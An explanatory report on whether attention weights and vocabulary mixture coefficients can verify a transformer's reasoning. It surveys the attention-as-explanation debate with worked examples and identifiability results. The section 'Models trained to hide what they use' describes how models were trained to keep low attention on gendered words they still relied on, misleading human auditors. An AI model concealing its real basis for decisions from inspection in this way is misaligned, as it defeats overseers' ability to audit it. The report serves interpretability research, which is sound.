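# Can a model's reasoning be verified by inspecting its attention weights and vocabulary mixtures?

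## What are attention weights and vocabulary mixture coefficients, and what are they said to verify?

A language model takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that a Google team introduced in the 2017 paper "Attention is all you need". A transformer makes each prediction by doing millions or billions of multiplications on numbers with no obvious meaning, so a person who sees only the answer cannot tell how the model arrived at it.

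Attention weights are among the few numbers inside a model that are easy to interpret. Each is a share between 0 and 1 that measures how much one position in the text draws on another for information. Vocabulary mixture coefficients are also easy to interpret, but only some models have them. When an internal state is a weighted sum of word vectors, a word's coefficient is its weight in that sum. Some researchers restrict a model so that its states keep this form, which can lead to the strong claim that a person can check the model's reasoning directly by reading the attention weights and coefficients.

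### From text to prediction

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. Pythia-70m, a small research model, has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. In an example from *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), "The" is token number 510. The model uses that number to look up a vector, called the token embedding, in a table it learned in training. The embedding is the same wherever the token occurs, so the model also needs some way to encode the token's position.

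Each token in the input has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding. The model is a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every residual stream. The textbook chapter *Transformers* gives a range of 12 to 96 or more layers, though the small research models in this field often have six. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* compares these additions to tributaries joining a river. Residual streams are hard to read because, by the later layers, each one mixes the additions from all the layers before it.

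Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention is the only part of the model that can move information from one position to another. The feed-forward network works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix of learned numbers, applies a simple non-linear function (one common choice replaces every negative number with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model scores each token in the vocabulary by comparing the final vector with that token's output vector, then converts the scores into probabilities.

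### One attention head, worked through

Attention runs as several parallel units in each layer, the attention heads. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so produces a query, a key and a value. In the 2017 design, by the account in *The Convergence of AI code and Cortical Functioning* (2020), the layers work on vectors of 512 numbers, and each head reduces them to queries, keys and values of 64. How well the query at one position matches the key at another determines the attention weight between them. The value vector is the content that passes along. In one formula, the head computes

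softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, one row per position. The product QKᵀ is a table of scores, each the dot product of one query and one key. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query, keeps them from growing with d. Softmax then exponentiates each score and divides the result by the row's total, so that each row becomes a set of positive weights that sum to 1. In a model that writes from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so its weights on later ones are zero.

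With vectors of two numbers, all of this can be calculated by hand. *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026) analyzes a real model of that size, a one-layer, one-head transformer with two-dimensional embeddings and a vocabulary of the integers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. The example below uses the three tokens "cup", "fell" and "it". The query at "it" is (1, 1), and the keys and values are invented.

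| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (2, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.576 | (4, 0) |
| fell | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.284 | (0, 2) |
| it | (1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.140 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 7.141, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The head's output at "it" is the weighted sum of the values:

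0.576 × (4, 0) + 0.284 × (0, 2) + 0.140 × (1, 1) = (2.44, 0.71)

In a standard transformer, the model multiplies this result by one more learned matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at "it". The same head also produces a row of weights for "fell", covering "cup" and "fell", and a row for "cup", where "cup" itself has a weight of 1 because no token comes before it.

### Writing a state as a mixture of words

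A vector inside the model sometimes equals a weighted sum of token embeddings. *The Illusion of Superposition* (2026), a study of models that reason in vectors instead of written words, defines such a state as Σ αₖeₖ, where eₖ is the embedding of vocabulary item k and the αₖ are non-negative and sum to 1. The αₖ are the vocabulary mixture coefficients.

Suppose the vocabulary has only two items, "red" with embedding (2, 0) and "blue" with embedding (0, 4). The state (1.4, 1.2) is then 0.7 × (2, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 4), so the coefficient of "red" is 0.7 and that of "blue" is 0.3. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) uses a looser definition, in which any linear combination of embeddings qualifies, so coefficients can be below zero or above one. Such coefficients can't be read as shares, and it is unclear what anyone could learn about the model's reasoning from a coefficient of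 −0.4 for "blue".

Mixture coefficients are easy to confuse with the output of the logit lens, a popular tool. The lens applies the model's final prediction step early, to a state from the middle of the model, to show which tokens score highest, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes. For the state above, with the embeddings also used as output vectors, "red" scores 2.8 and "blue" scores 4.8, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. The lens ranks "blue" far ahead, although the state is 70% "red", because the embedding of "blue" is longer. Both calculations are correct, since the lens shows what the model would predict if it stopped there, while the coefficients show what the state is made of. According to the survey, the lens's main limitation is that it assumes intermediate states are in the same vector space as the output vocabulary.

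Attention weights turn into mixture coefficients under one condition. If the value vectors are the token embeddings themselves, with no learned matrix in between, then the head's output at "it" is 0.576 parts "cup", 0.284 parts "fell" and 0.140 parts "it". The weights of the head are the coefficients of the mixture. (If a token occurs twice in the text, its coefficient is the sum of its two weights.)

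### The claim

At least one group has built models that meet this condition. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, Kerce and Fox (2026) divide the residual stream into a token stream, which is tied to token embeddings, and a context stream, which is not. In their most constrained version, the token stream keeps the original embeddings through every layer. They write that attention patterns then "directly reveal which source tokens influence each position", because no learned representations have mixed in. In an ordinary transformer, the vector at "fell" already contains information from "cup" by the third layer, so a weight on that position is not simply a weight on the word "fell".

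In the companion paper, *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, Kerce and Fox (2026) go further. They use the raw token embeddings as values and also leave out the output matrix, so attention writes a mixture of embeddings in the sense just defined. Each head handles only its own slice of every embedding. Their stated goal is language models whose "internal reasoning processes can be directly observed and understood".

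This report examines a claim that generalizes from designs like these. The claim is that if symbolic constraints tie a model's internal states to vocabulary items, a person can verify its reasoning by reading the attention weights and the mixture coefficients. A symbolic constraint is a restriction built into a model that keeps some of its internal quantities tied to discrete, nameable items, such as words.

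This claim is stronger than what Kerce and Fox assert. They recommend the most constrained design for safety-critical systems that need transparency, but caution in *The Dual-Stream Transformer* that the architecture "does not automatically make all model behavior transparent". *In Transformer We Trust* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, discusses a system of cooperating agents whose designers replaced soft attention with explicit rules in code, and concludes that this lets human operators "inspect and verify" the agents' strategy. But unlike a rule in code, which covers every case to which it applies, an attention weight belongs to one head at one position in one text.

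A test from the companion paper illustrates how someone would read attention weights. Tim sees a box and a key, and then he uses "it". At the position of "it", one head in the constrained model gave "key" a weight of 0.303 with the nouns in one order and 0.409 in the other. A reader would naturally conclude that the model takes "it" to mean the key in either order. But somebody had to know which head to look at. The model has six layers of six heads, which together produce about 4.5 million weights on a 500-token text. Kerce and Fox count it as an advantage of their design that the useful heads for this task are close together, in the fourth and fifth layers.

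### Explaining an answer and verifying a claim

Whether the reader's conclusion about the key is correct depends on a distinction that Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg set out in 2020 between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the output. A heat map that highlights "key" is plausible because a person would have reasoned that way, and it would be just as plausible if the model had really relied on another head that favors the most recent noun. A map that puts most of its weight on a comma is implausible but may be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore warned against using human approval to measure faithfulness. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether the attention weights of ordinary models are faithful explanations.

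Even a fully faithful explanation, such as "The model took 'it' to mean the key in this sentence," accounts for only one output on one input. Verification here means establishing that a stated claim about a model holds for every input in a stated range. For example, the claim might be "Whenever a sentence mentions one tool and one container, the model takes 'it' to mean the tool." Individual readings can't verify this claim unless they cover every sentence in the range.

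Whether it is practical to check every possible input depends on the model. The tiny integer model in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* has a vocabulary of 12 tokens and a window of eight, which makes about 430 million full-length inputs, and a computer could run through them all. With Pythia's vocabulary, there are already about 127 trillion inputs of just three tokens. Beyond toy sizes, verification therefore needs an argument that covers many inputs at once. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) pursues this with solvers, programs that return either a proof that an explanation holds or a counterexample to it. One counterexample in that paper refuted a whole family of candidate programs, though not every possible program.

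"Checking the reasoning" also combines two tasks, finding out what the model did and judging whether that was sound. *Eidoku* (2025), which proposes a checking step outside the model, argues that attention indicates relevance within the model's own computation and provides no principled ground for rejecting a step that lacks support. If a model draws on the wrong sentence in a contract, its attention weights may accurately show which sentence it used, but the reader has to know that the sentence is the wrong one.

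### What has to be true for the claim to hold

The claim holds only if the numbers are exact, they drive the output, and they cover the whole computation.

Exactness means that the numbers a person reads are the ones the model computed with. Attention weights meet this standard almost trivially, because the 0.576 on "cup" is an intermediate result that any software running the model can print. The mixture coefficients of a head's output follow from the arithmetic if the values are raw embeddings. In other models, someone has to fit coefficients to a state afterward, and the fit may be approximate.

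A number can be exact and still make little difference to the answer. In the worked example, "cup" has twice the weight of "fell" but contributes nothing to the second number of the output, because its value vector has a zero there. Later layers may also not use the head's output. Finding out whether a quantity matters requires intervention, which means changing it and observing what happens to the output. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), which studies models that give written reasons for their answers, makes a similar distinction between two kinds of evidence. Information is decodable from a model's internal states if a small classifier can predict the correct label from them. Testing whether the explanation and the answer depend on each other requires stronger evidence, such as the effect of swapping in a different explanation or replacing an internal state with one from another run.

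Coverage, the most demanding part, requires that the weights and coefficients together account for everything that led to the answer. In Kerce and Fox's design, the feed-forward network reads both streams and writes to the context stream, whose vectors are not tied to words. Queries and keys are computed from the sum of the two streams, so the unconstrained context stream also influences the attention weights. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that further analysis is needed to understand why attention selects certain tokens and what the feed-forward network then does with them.

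A designer can block some direct paths for information by fixing attention weights at zero. *Decodable but Not Faithful* includes an experiment on the board game Go in which the input consists of the board, a written explanation, and a claim about the board. A mask sets every attention weight from the claim to the board to zero, so no information passes directly from the board to the claim. But the explanation's positions do attend to the board, and their vectors can carry information that isn't in the explanation's text, so information about the board may still reach the claim through them.

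## Does changing the attention weights change the prediction?

In 2019, several research groups shuffled, replaced or deleted the attention weights in small text classifiers built on recurrent networks, and the predictions often barely changed. A long dispute followed over whether attention weights explain anything. Scrambling the weights harms predictions far more in translation models and transformers.

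Most of the models in the dispute are simpler than a transformer. A recurrent network, usually a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word, called a hidden state. A single attention layer then gives each word a weight, and the weighted sum of the hidden states goes to an output layer, which might compute the probability that a movie review is positive. Each text has only one list of weights, so the list is easy to turn into a heat map. But because the network reads the whole text before the attention layer assigns weights, the hidden state at one word can contain information from any other word.

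### Shuffling and replacing the weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models of this kind on several tasks, most of which were classification with two possible answers, such as positive or negative reviews, hockey or baseball posts, and hospital records with or without a diabetes code. The others were question answering and natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

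Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change in the word's input, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out importance is how much deleting the word changes the output. They made the comparison with Kendall's τ, which checks whether two rankings put each pair of words in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, 0 if they are unrelated, and 0.4 if they agree on 70% of pairs.

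For IMDb movie reviews, attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out importance. For the hockey and baseball posts, the average correlation with gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. No average on any task exceeded 0.47.

Kendall's τ counts unimportant words as much as important ones, so noise could explain some of the disagreement. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but doubted that noise explained all of it, for two reasons. Gradients and leave-one-out importance generally agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either. Also, when they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to at least 0.65 on every classification task. They suspected that the BiLSTM weakened the correlation because it mixes information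 between words before attention assigns the weights.

In their second test, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times while keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. (If the probabilities of two classes go from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.80 and 0.20, the change is 0.10.) In one negative review, a heat map of the weights would make the word "waste" look largely responsible for the verdict, but the median change was 0.006. The output also changed very little for many texts in the other datasets, even when one word had a very large weight.

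Jain and Wallace then searched for what they called adversarial attention. For each text, they looked for weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights on a scale from 0, for identical sets, to about 0.69, for sets with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights whose difference from the originals was close to that maximum. In the negative review, moving the emphasis from "waste" to "was" left the score at 0.01, which is strongly negative. They argued that the two words can't both be the one responsible for the score, so highlighting either is misleading.

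The diabetes records were an exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot, probably because a few words in those records are almost enough to identify the disease. Jain and Wallace conceded that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not the ground truth, and that the model's own attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights.

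### Deleting weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith used an easier test, in which the weights had to correctly rank only the hidden states that the attention layer receives, not the words of the text. Their models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon.

The method was to set some weights to zero and rescale the others so that they sum to 1 again. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, setting the first to zero and rescaling the rest gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink to a size that the output layer was never trained on.

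Deleting the largest attention weight usually affected the output more than deleting a random one, as expected if larger weights mark more important inputs. But it changed the model's decision in only about 9% to 14% of texts, although these models typically divided their attention among ten or fewer sentences. Part of the reason may be that texts repeat information, which would not count against attention weights as explanations. For example, a question about sports can mention sports in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

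Serrano and Smith therefore also deleted weights one at a time, starting with the largest, and counted how many deletions it took to change the decision. If the largest weights matter most to the decision, a few deletions should be enough. They compared this order with a random order, an order based on gradients, and an order based on the product of gradient and attention weight. The attention order often needed fewer deletions than the random order, but clearly more than the gradient order. In every model with an encoder that mixed information between words, the texts for which the gradient order needed fewer deletions outnumbered those for which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In some models, which spread their attention over hundreds of individual words, the decision often changed only after all the large weights and many of the tiny ones had been deleted.

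The encoder made a big difference here too. Decisions flipped sooner when the encoder could combine a word only with its two neighbors on each side, and sooner still with no encoder. Without one, attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

*Robust Infidelity* (2023) argues that deletion tests penalize a model for being robust, since a model that still gets the right answer after losing some words may simply be good at its task. It concludes that deletion scores can compare explanations of the same model but not the interpretability of different models. If so, the finding that gradients beat attention within a model stands, but the comparison between encoders is less secure. However, Jain and Wallace found the same pattern across encoders using correlations, which don't depend on flipping a decision.

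### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from shuffled and adversarial weights. Their first objection was that a model computes its attention weights with parameters it learned together with all its other parts, so replacing the weights produces a different model from the one that needs explaining.

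Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that the search for adversarial weights had too much freedom. Suppose a text has three words, which would individually give outputs of 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) fall on entirely different words, yet both produce a weighted average of 2. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so there are far more ways to arrive at the same number, and Jain and Wallace ran a new search for each text. Finding strange weights for each text separately doesn't show that any model would produce them, because a real model has to compute the weights for all texts, including new ones, with a single set of parameters. To show that a different set of weights is a real alternative, someone has to train a model that generates it.

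Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on Jain and Wallace's classification tasks. In the first, they trained a model with equal attention weights to see whether it did worse. They measured performance by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. With equal weights, the score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 for business and world news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 for hockey and baseball. They wrote that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets, which removed the task with the lowest correlations in the original study.

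The second test measured how much attention weights vary by chance, by training the same model eight times from different random starting values. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from movie reviews, the weights were surprisingly stable. They varied a lot on hospital records of patients without diabetes, which makes the very different adversarial weights for those records less impressive.

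The third test trained an entire model as an adversary, rewarding it for giving the same predictions as the original model with attention weights as different as possible. On IMDb reviews, one such model reached an average difference of 0.615, close to the maximum of about 0.69, and had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes records, a model with a similar difference, 0.646, scored 0.690, against 0.775 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can be easy to manipulate, but considerably less easy than it had appeared from the separate searches.

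The last test checked whether a set of attention weights contains useful information. It used a simple network that processes each word without context, trained on the task with those attention weights held fixed. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
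| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights outperformed equal weights on all four tasks, and even outperformed the weights the simple network learned itself. The adversary's weights did much worse on three tasks. On anemia, they did as well as the original weights, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the skewed data and to a few strongly indicative words that are hard for an adversary to avoid.

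The diagnostic is good evidence that ordinary attention weights are not arbitrary, since a different network could use them. It is weaker evidence about why the original model gave a particular answer, because a word can be informative for the task in general without deciding the answer for a given text. The adversary trained on IMDb also predicts as well as the original model while giving high attention weights to different words.

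### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, tested whether someone could deliberately make a model's attention weights misleading. They trained models to put very little attention on certain words while still using them. In one task, the model read a short biography and predicted whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers selected the data so that gender helped with the prediction. A BiLSTM was right about 96% of the time with the gendered words and 93% without them. When it was trained to put almost no attention on those words, it still reached 96%.

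The same approach worked on BERT, an early transformer from Google, with little or no loss of accuracy on most tasks. It worked even when the researchers required the weights on those words to be low in every attention head, so an auditor checking each head would not have noticed.

They then showed heat maps from the BiLSTM models to three graduate students, who judged 50 predictions from each version. The students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the original model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's. They rated the misleading heat maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 they gave the original ones. The panel was small, but its members agreed almost perfectly, and a few successful deceptions are enough to show that these heat maps can mislead people.

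An auditor who sees only the weights therefore can't conclude from a weight near zero that the model ignores a word. The information may have reached the answer through the hidden states of neighboring words, and a manipulated model's heat map can look sensible. Pruthi and colleagues note that even if ordinary attention weights are informative, relying on them requires knowing what objective the developer trained the model on. An auditor who can run the model can do better by changing "Ms." to "Mr." and checking whether the prediction changes.

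Attention weights can also be misleading when no one intended them to be. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey and Vashisht, 2022) studies classification problems in which the correct answer depends on only one small segment of the input. It shows that ordinary training sometimes produces an accurate model whose attention doesn't reliably identify that segment.

### Why use attention when other methods exist?

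Jain and Wallace judged attention by comparing it with gradients. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone who trusts gradients enough for that comparison wouldn't just use the gradients. In their reading of the literature, people who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction, and the implied user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Input-importance methods, also called saliency methods, are designed to provide this.

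There are three main families of methods for measuring how much each input contributes to a model's output. Occlusion methods, such as leave-one-out importance, remove a word and measure how the output changes. Propagation methods start from the output score and divide it among the inputs of each layer, working backward until every word has a share. Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the output is to each input, and some multiply this by the input itself because a model can be sensitive to an input that contributed nothing. If the output is 3a + b, with a = 0 and b = 2, the output is three times as sensitive to a as to b, but all of its value comes from b.

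Bastings and Filippova prefer saliency methods because they typically take into account the whole path from the input words to the output, while an attention weight reflects only one point along that path. They also reject the argument that attention is more convenient, since computing a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the model. Attention isn't necessarily better even in translation, where researchers first used it to show which words correspond. Bastings and Filippova cite a 2019 study by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods matched words between the two languages more accurately than attention did.

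The best reply is that input-importance methods have problems too, and Bastings and Filippova acknowledge several of them. Deleting a word can create a text unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Some methods give unintuitive results. A list with one score per word also can't show how words combine, as "not" and "good" do.

The methods also disagree with each other. Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with five established methods and found only slight agreement among them, according to *Is Attention Explanation?*, a 2022 review of the dispute by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues. A low correlation between attention and one of these methods may therefore reflect a fault in either. This undermines Jain and Wallace's first test, the part of their study that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted. Gradients and leave-one-out scores did agree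 fairly well in the original experiments, but both measure how the output responds to a change in the input, so they could share errors.

Bibal and colleagues offer two answers. First, models already learn attention weights to improve performance, so it would be useful if the weights could also serve as an explanation without an additional tool. Second, the dispute has led researchers to redesign attention so that it explains more. The first answer gives no reason to think that the weights of existing models are faithful. Some results support the second. For example, Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states more distinct from one another, and reported that the attention weights became both more faithful and more plausible.

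Attention weights are also easier to read. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021), which used Jain and Wallace's datasets and BiLSTM model, found that attention was concentrated on far fewer words than other importance measures. This is an advantage if the measures are equally faithful. It is unclear whether training models to concentrate attention even further helps. Pandey and Vashisht found that such training improved interpretability on their tasks, but a study by Meister and colleagues, discussed by Bibal and colleagues, found that concentrating attention further generally weakened its agreement with other methods.

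### Translation, paired texts and transformers

Text classification may have been a poor choice for the original experiments. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) shuffled the attention weights of recurrent models on a wider range of tasks. Accuracy at classifying a single text fell by about 4 percentage points on average. But in one model for natural language inference, accuracy fell from 76% to 35%, and on simple questions about a short story it fell from 96% to 28%. A translation model's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 31.3 to 1.6.

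Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text does little more than scale each word's contribution, whereas in the other tasks the weights also depend on a second text or on the translation so far. They conclude that attention does reflect the model's reasoning in those tasks.

In Vashishth and colleagues' models for paired texts, the output layer receives only a weighted sum of the first text's hidden states, so the second text can influence the answer only through the weights. With equal weights, the model has no access to the second text, and its accuracy on natural language inference drops to about 34%, which is what guessing among three labels would achieve. This shows only that the model needs the weights, not that the word with the largest weight is the reason for the answer. Jain and Wallace found a correlation of only about 0.4 between attention and gradients on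 this task. Vashishth and colleagues do have more direct evidence that the largest weight matters, since deleting it in the paired-text tasks changed the output substantially more than deleting a random one.

The researchers also tested transformers, where the original result did not hold. Shuffling the attention weights in BERT and in a translation transformer substantially reduced performance on all three types of task, including the classification of single texts. A transformer uses attention to move information between positions, so shuffling the weights disrupts much more than a final average. However, the researchers shuffled whole layers, and progressively more of them, so the result shows that transformers need their attention patterns, but not that any particular large weight explains an answer.

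Other conclusions did hold for transformers. Pruthi and colleagues could manipulate BERT's weights as easily as a BiLSTM's. Neely and colleagues also found little agreement between methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The mixing of information that Jain and Wallace attributed to the BiLSTM also happens in transformers.

Defenders of attention also gained some evidence from transformers. In 2019, Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its direct object. Bibal and colleagues count this as a global explanation, which describes what part of a model generally does. A global explanation does not show why the model gave a particular answer, which was the main point in dispute. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention patterns as a source of hypotheses that researchers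 must then confirm by interventions such as ablation, which means disabling a component and measuring the effect.

### Two definitions of explanation

Reviewers have not settled whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, considers the dispute unlikely to end soon, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), Chaszczewicz argues that results vary too much between tasks and evaluation methods to guarantee that attention explains a model regardless of the task.

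Some of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace expect an explanation to identify the words responsible for a prediction, so a very different set of words should not explain it equally well. By this definition, their work and Serrano and Smith's make a strong case against reading the attention weights of recurrent classifiers as an explanation. The case is strongest when the encoder mixes information across the whole text, and it doesn't extend to simple encoders or to texts in which a few words determine the prediction.

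Under a stricter definition of causal explanation, attention weights would not qualify, whatever an experiment found. Grimsley and colleagues argued in 2020 that a causal explanation requires changing the attention weights while keeping everything else in the model the same, which they consider impossible in a deep network. According to Bibal and colleagues, Grimsley's group proposed looking for non-causal kinds of explanation instead.

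Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". If an explanation only has to be plausible, other explanations don't refute it, and the proper test is human judgment. Neither Wiegreffe and Pinter nor Jain and Wallace ran such a test, but Vashishth and colleagues did. Their judges found the three most heavily weighted words relevant in 84% of movie reviews and over 98% of story questions. Faithfulness is a stricter standard, which requires an explanation to match the model's actual reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained weights contain information about which words matter for a task, but they also confirmed that some models can make the same predictions with very different weights. They advised researchers not to treat attention as the "one true, faithful interpretation" of how a model gets from input to output.

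## What do attention weights leave out?

A token with a small attention weight can dominate a head's output while one with a large weight contributes almost nothing, because a token's contribution also depends on its value vector. In large language models, for example, most of the weight often goes to a first token that contributes very little. The weights also don't show whether different weights would have given the same result, which earlier tokens the content in a value vector came from, why a head attended to a position, or what the feed-forward network does with the content afterward.

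### Large weights on short vectors

The output of a head at position i is a weighted sum:

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and xⱼ is the vector at j. The function f applies the value matrix and then the output matrix, so f(xⱼ) is what the head would add to the residual stream if all its weight were on j. Position j contributes αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). If one token has a weight of 0.9 and its f(xⱼ) has length 0.1, its contribution has length 0.09. If another has a weight of 0.1 and its f(xⱼ) has length 5, its contribution has length 0.5. The second contribution is more than five times as long, but a heat map of the weights would give the first token nine times the emphasis.

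*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured these lengths, or norms, in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the length of f(x) typically varied between 0.78 and 1.22 times its mean. That variation is too small for a token with a weight of 0.1 to contribute more than one with a weight of 0.6. But in the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, and for some tokens they were systematically small where the weights were large.

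The clearest case was [SEP], a marker that separates passages in BERT's input. Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that [SEP] receives very large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 between the weight on [SEP] and the length of its vector, so short vectors largely canceled out the large weights. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. BERT also seems to reduce the influence of common words through shorter vectors rather than smaller weights. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and 0.06 with attention weight.

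Translation allows a check against a known answer, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English word. In the best layer of one translation model, matching words by the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8%. Matching by the largest norm reduced it to 25.0%, better than the 28.4% of a standard alignment program. The choice of layer mattered much more. Averaged over all layers, the error rate was 60.4% even with norms.

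Norms are also incomplete, because they ignore direction. If one token contributes (5, 0) and another contributes (−5, 0), both look important, but their sum is zero. Kerce and Fox use raw token embeddings as values. These can still differ in length, but the lengths are easy to look up because each token's value is the same wherever the token occurs.

### Different weights, same output

Suppose a head with two-dimensional value vectors attends to four tokens. The table shows the weights it computed and a very different set that would have produced exactly the same output.

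| Token | Value | Computed weight | Alternative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| red | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| cup | (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| fell | (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Head output | | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

The two sets of weights differ by 0.3 × (1, −1, −1, 1). Adding any multiple of (1, −1, −1, 1) to the weights leaves the output unchanged, because the values of "the" and "fell" have the same sum, (1, 1), as the values of "red" and "cup".

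Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that such alternatives are unavoidable in long texts. Let T be the matrix whose n rows are the transformed vectors f(x) for each token. A row of weights a produces the output aT, and a + z produces the same output whenever zT = 0. Every row of T comes from a value vector of only d numbers, so at most d rows can be linearly independent. The vectors z with zT = 0 therefore form a space of at least n − d dimensions.

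Adding such a z doesn't always give valid attention weights, which have to sum to 1 and can't be negative. In a text with only "the", "red" and "cup", raising the weight of "the" wouldn't affect the output, since its value is zero, but the weights would no longer sum to 1. Requiring the entries of z to sum to zero fixes this and removes at most one more dimension, leaving at least n − d − 1. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of the remaining directions keeps them positive, although the step may have to be tiny if some weights are close to zero.

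BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so for any text of 66 tokens or more, other valid attention weights would give the same head output. A head with 128 dimensions, a common size in newer models, has at least 9,871 independent directions in which its weights at the 10,000th token could change without affecting its output.

A further objection is that a model must be able to compute the alternative weights from queries and keys. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that this limits the whole table of weights, because the scores before softmax are products of queries and keys. The rank of the score table therefore can't exceed the number of entries in a key, which was 64 in their model. They constructed 1,000 alternative tables of weights for each of a sample of movie reviews with 66 to 128 tokens,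 and every table they obtained would have required a score table of higher rank.

This resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that someone has to show a model could produce the adversarial attention. But Bhardwaj and colleagues built their alternatives at random, and a random table almost never has low rank, so the experiment doesn't rule out alternatives that a model could compute. They still regard ordinary attention weights as prone to non-uniqueness. Their remedy is to lengthen the value vectors from 64 numbers to 512. In a trained model, this kept the weights unique up to about 380 tokens. It didn't hurt accuracy on movie reviews, which was 0.877, compared with 0.803 for the ordinary design with the same key size.

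Attention weights aren't false just because different weights could have produced the same output. If a shop's records show that $10 of sales came from items at $4 and $6, they are still accurate even though items at $3 and $7 would also have made $10. But we can't infer that the output would have been different if the weights had been. Naim and Asher (2024) argue in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* that a faithful explanation needs to support this kind of inference.

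Brunner and colleagues remove the part of the weights that has no effect, which is the component of a in the space where zT = 0, and call the rest effective attention. This eliminates the peak on [SEP] in BERT's middle layers, which agrees with the evidence from norms. But effective attention can be negative and need not sum to 1, so its values can't be read as shares.

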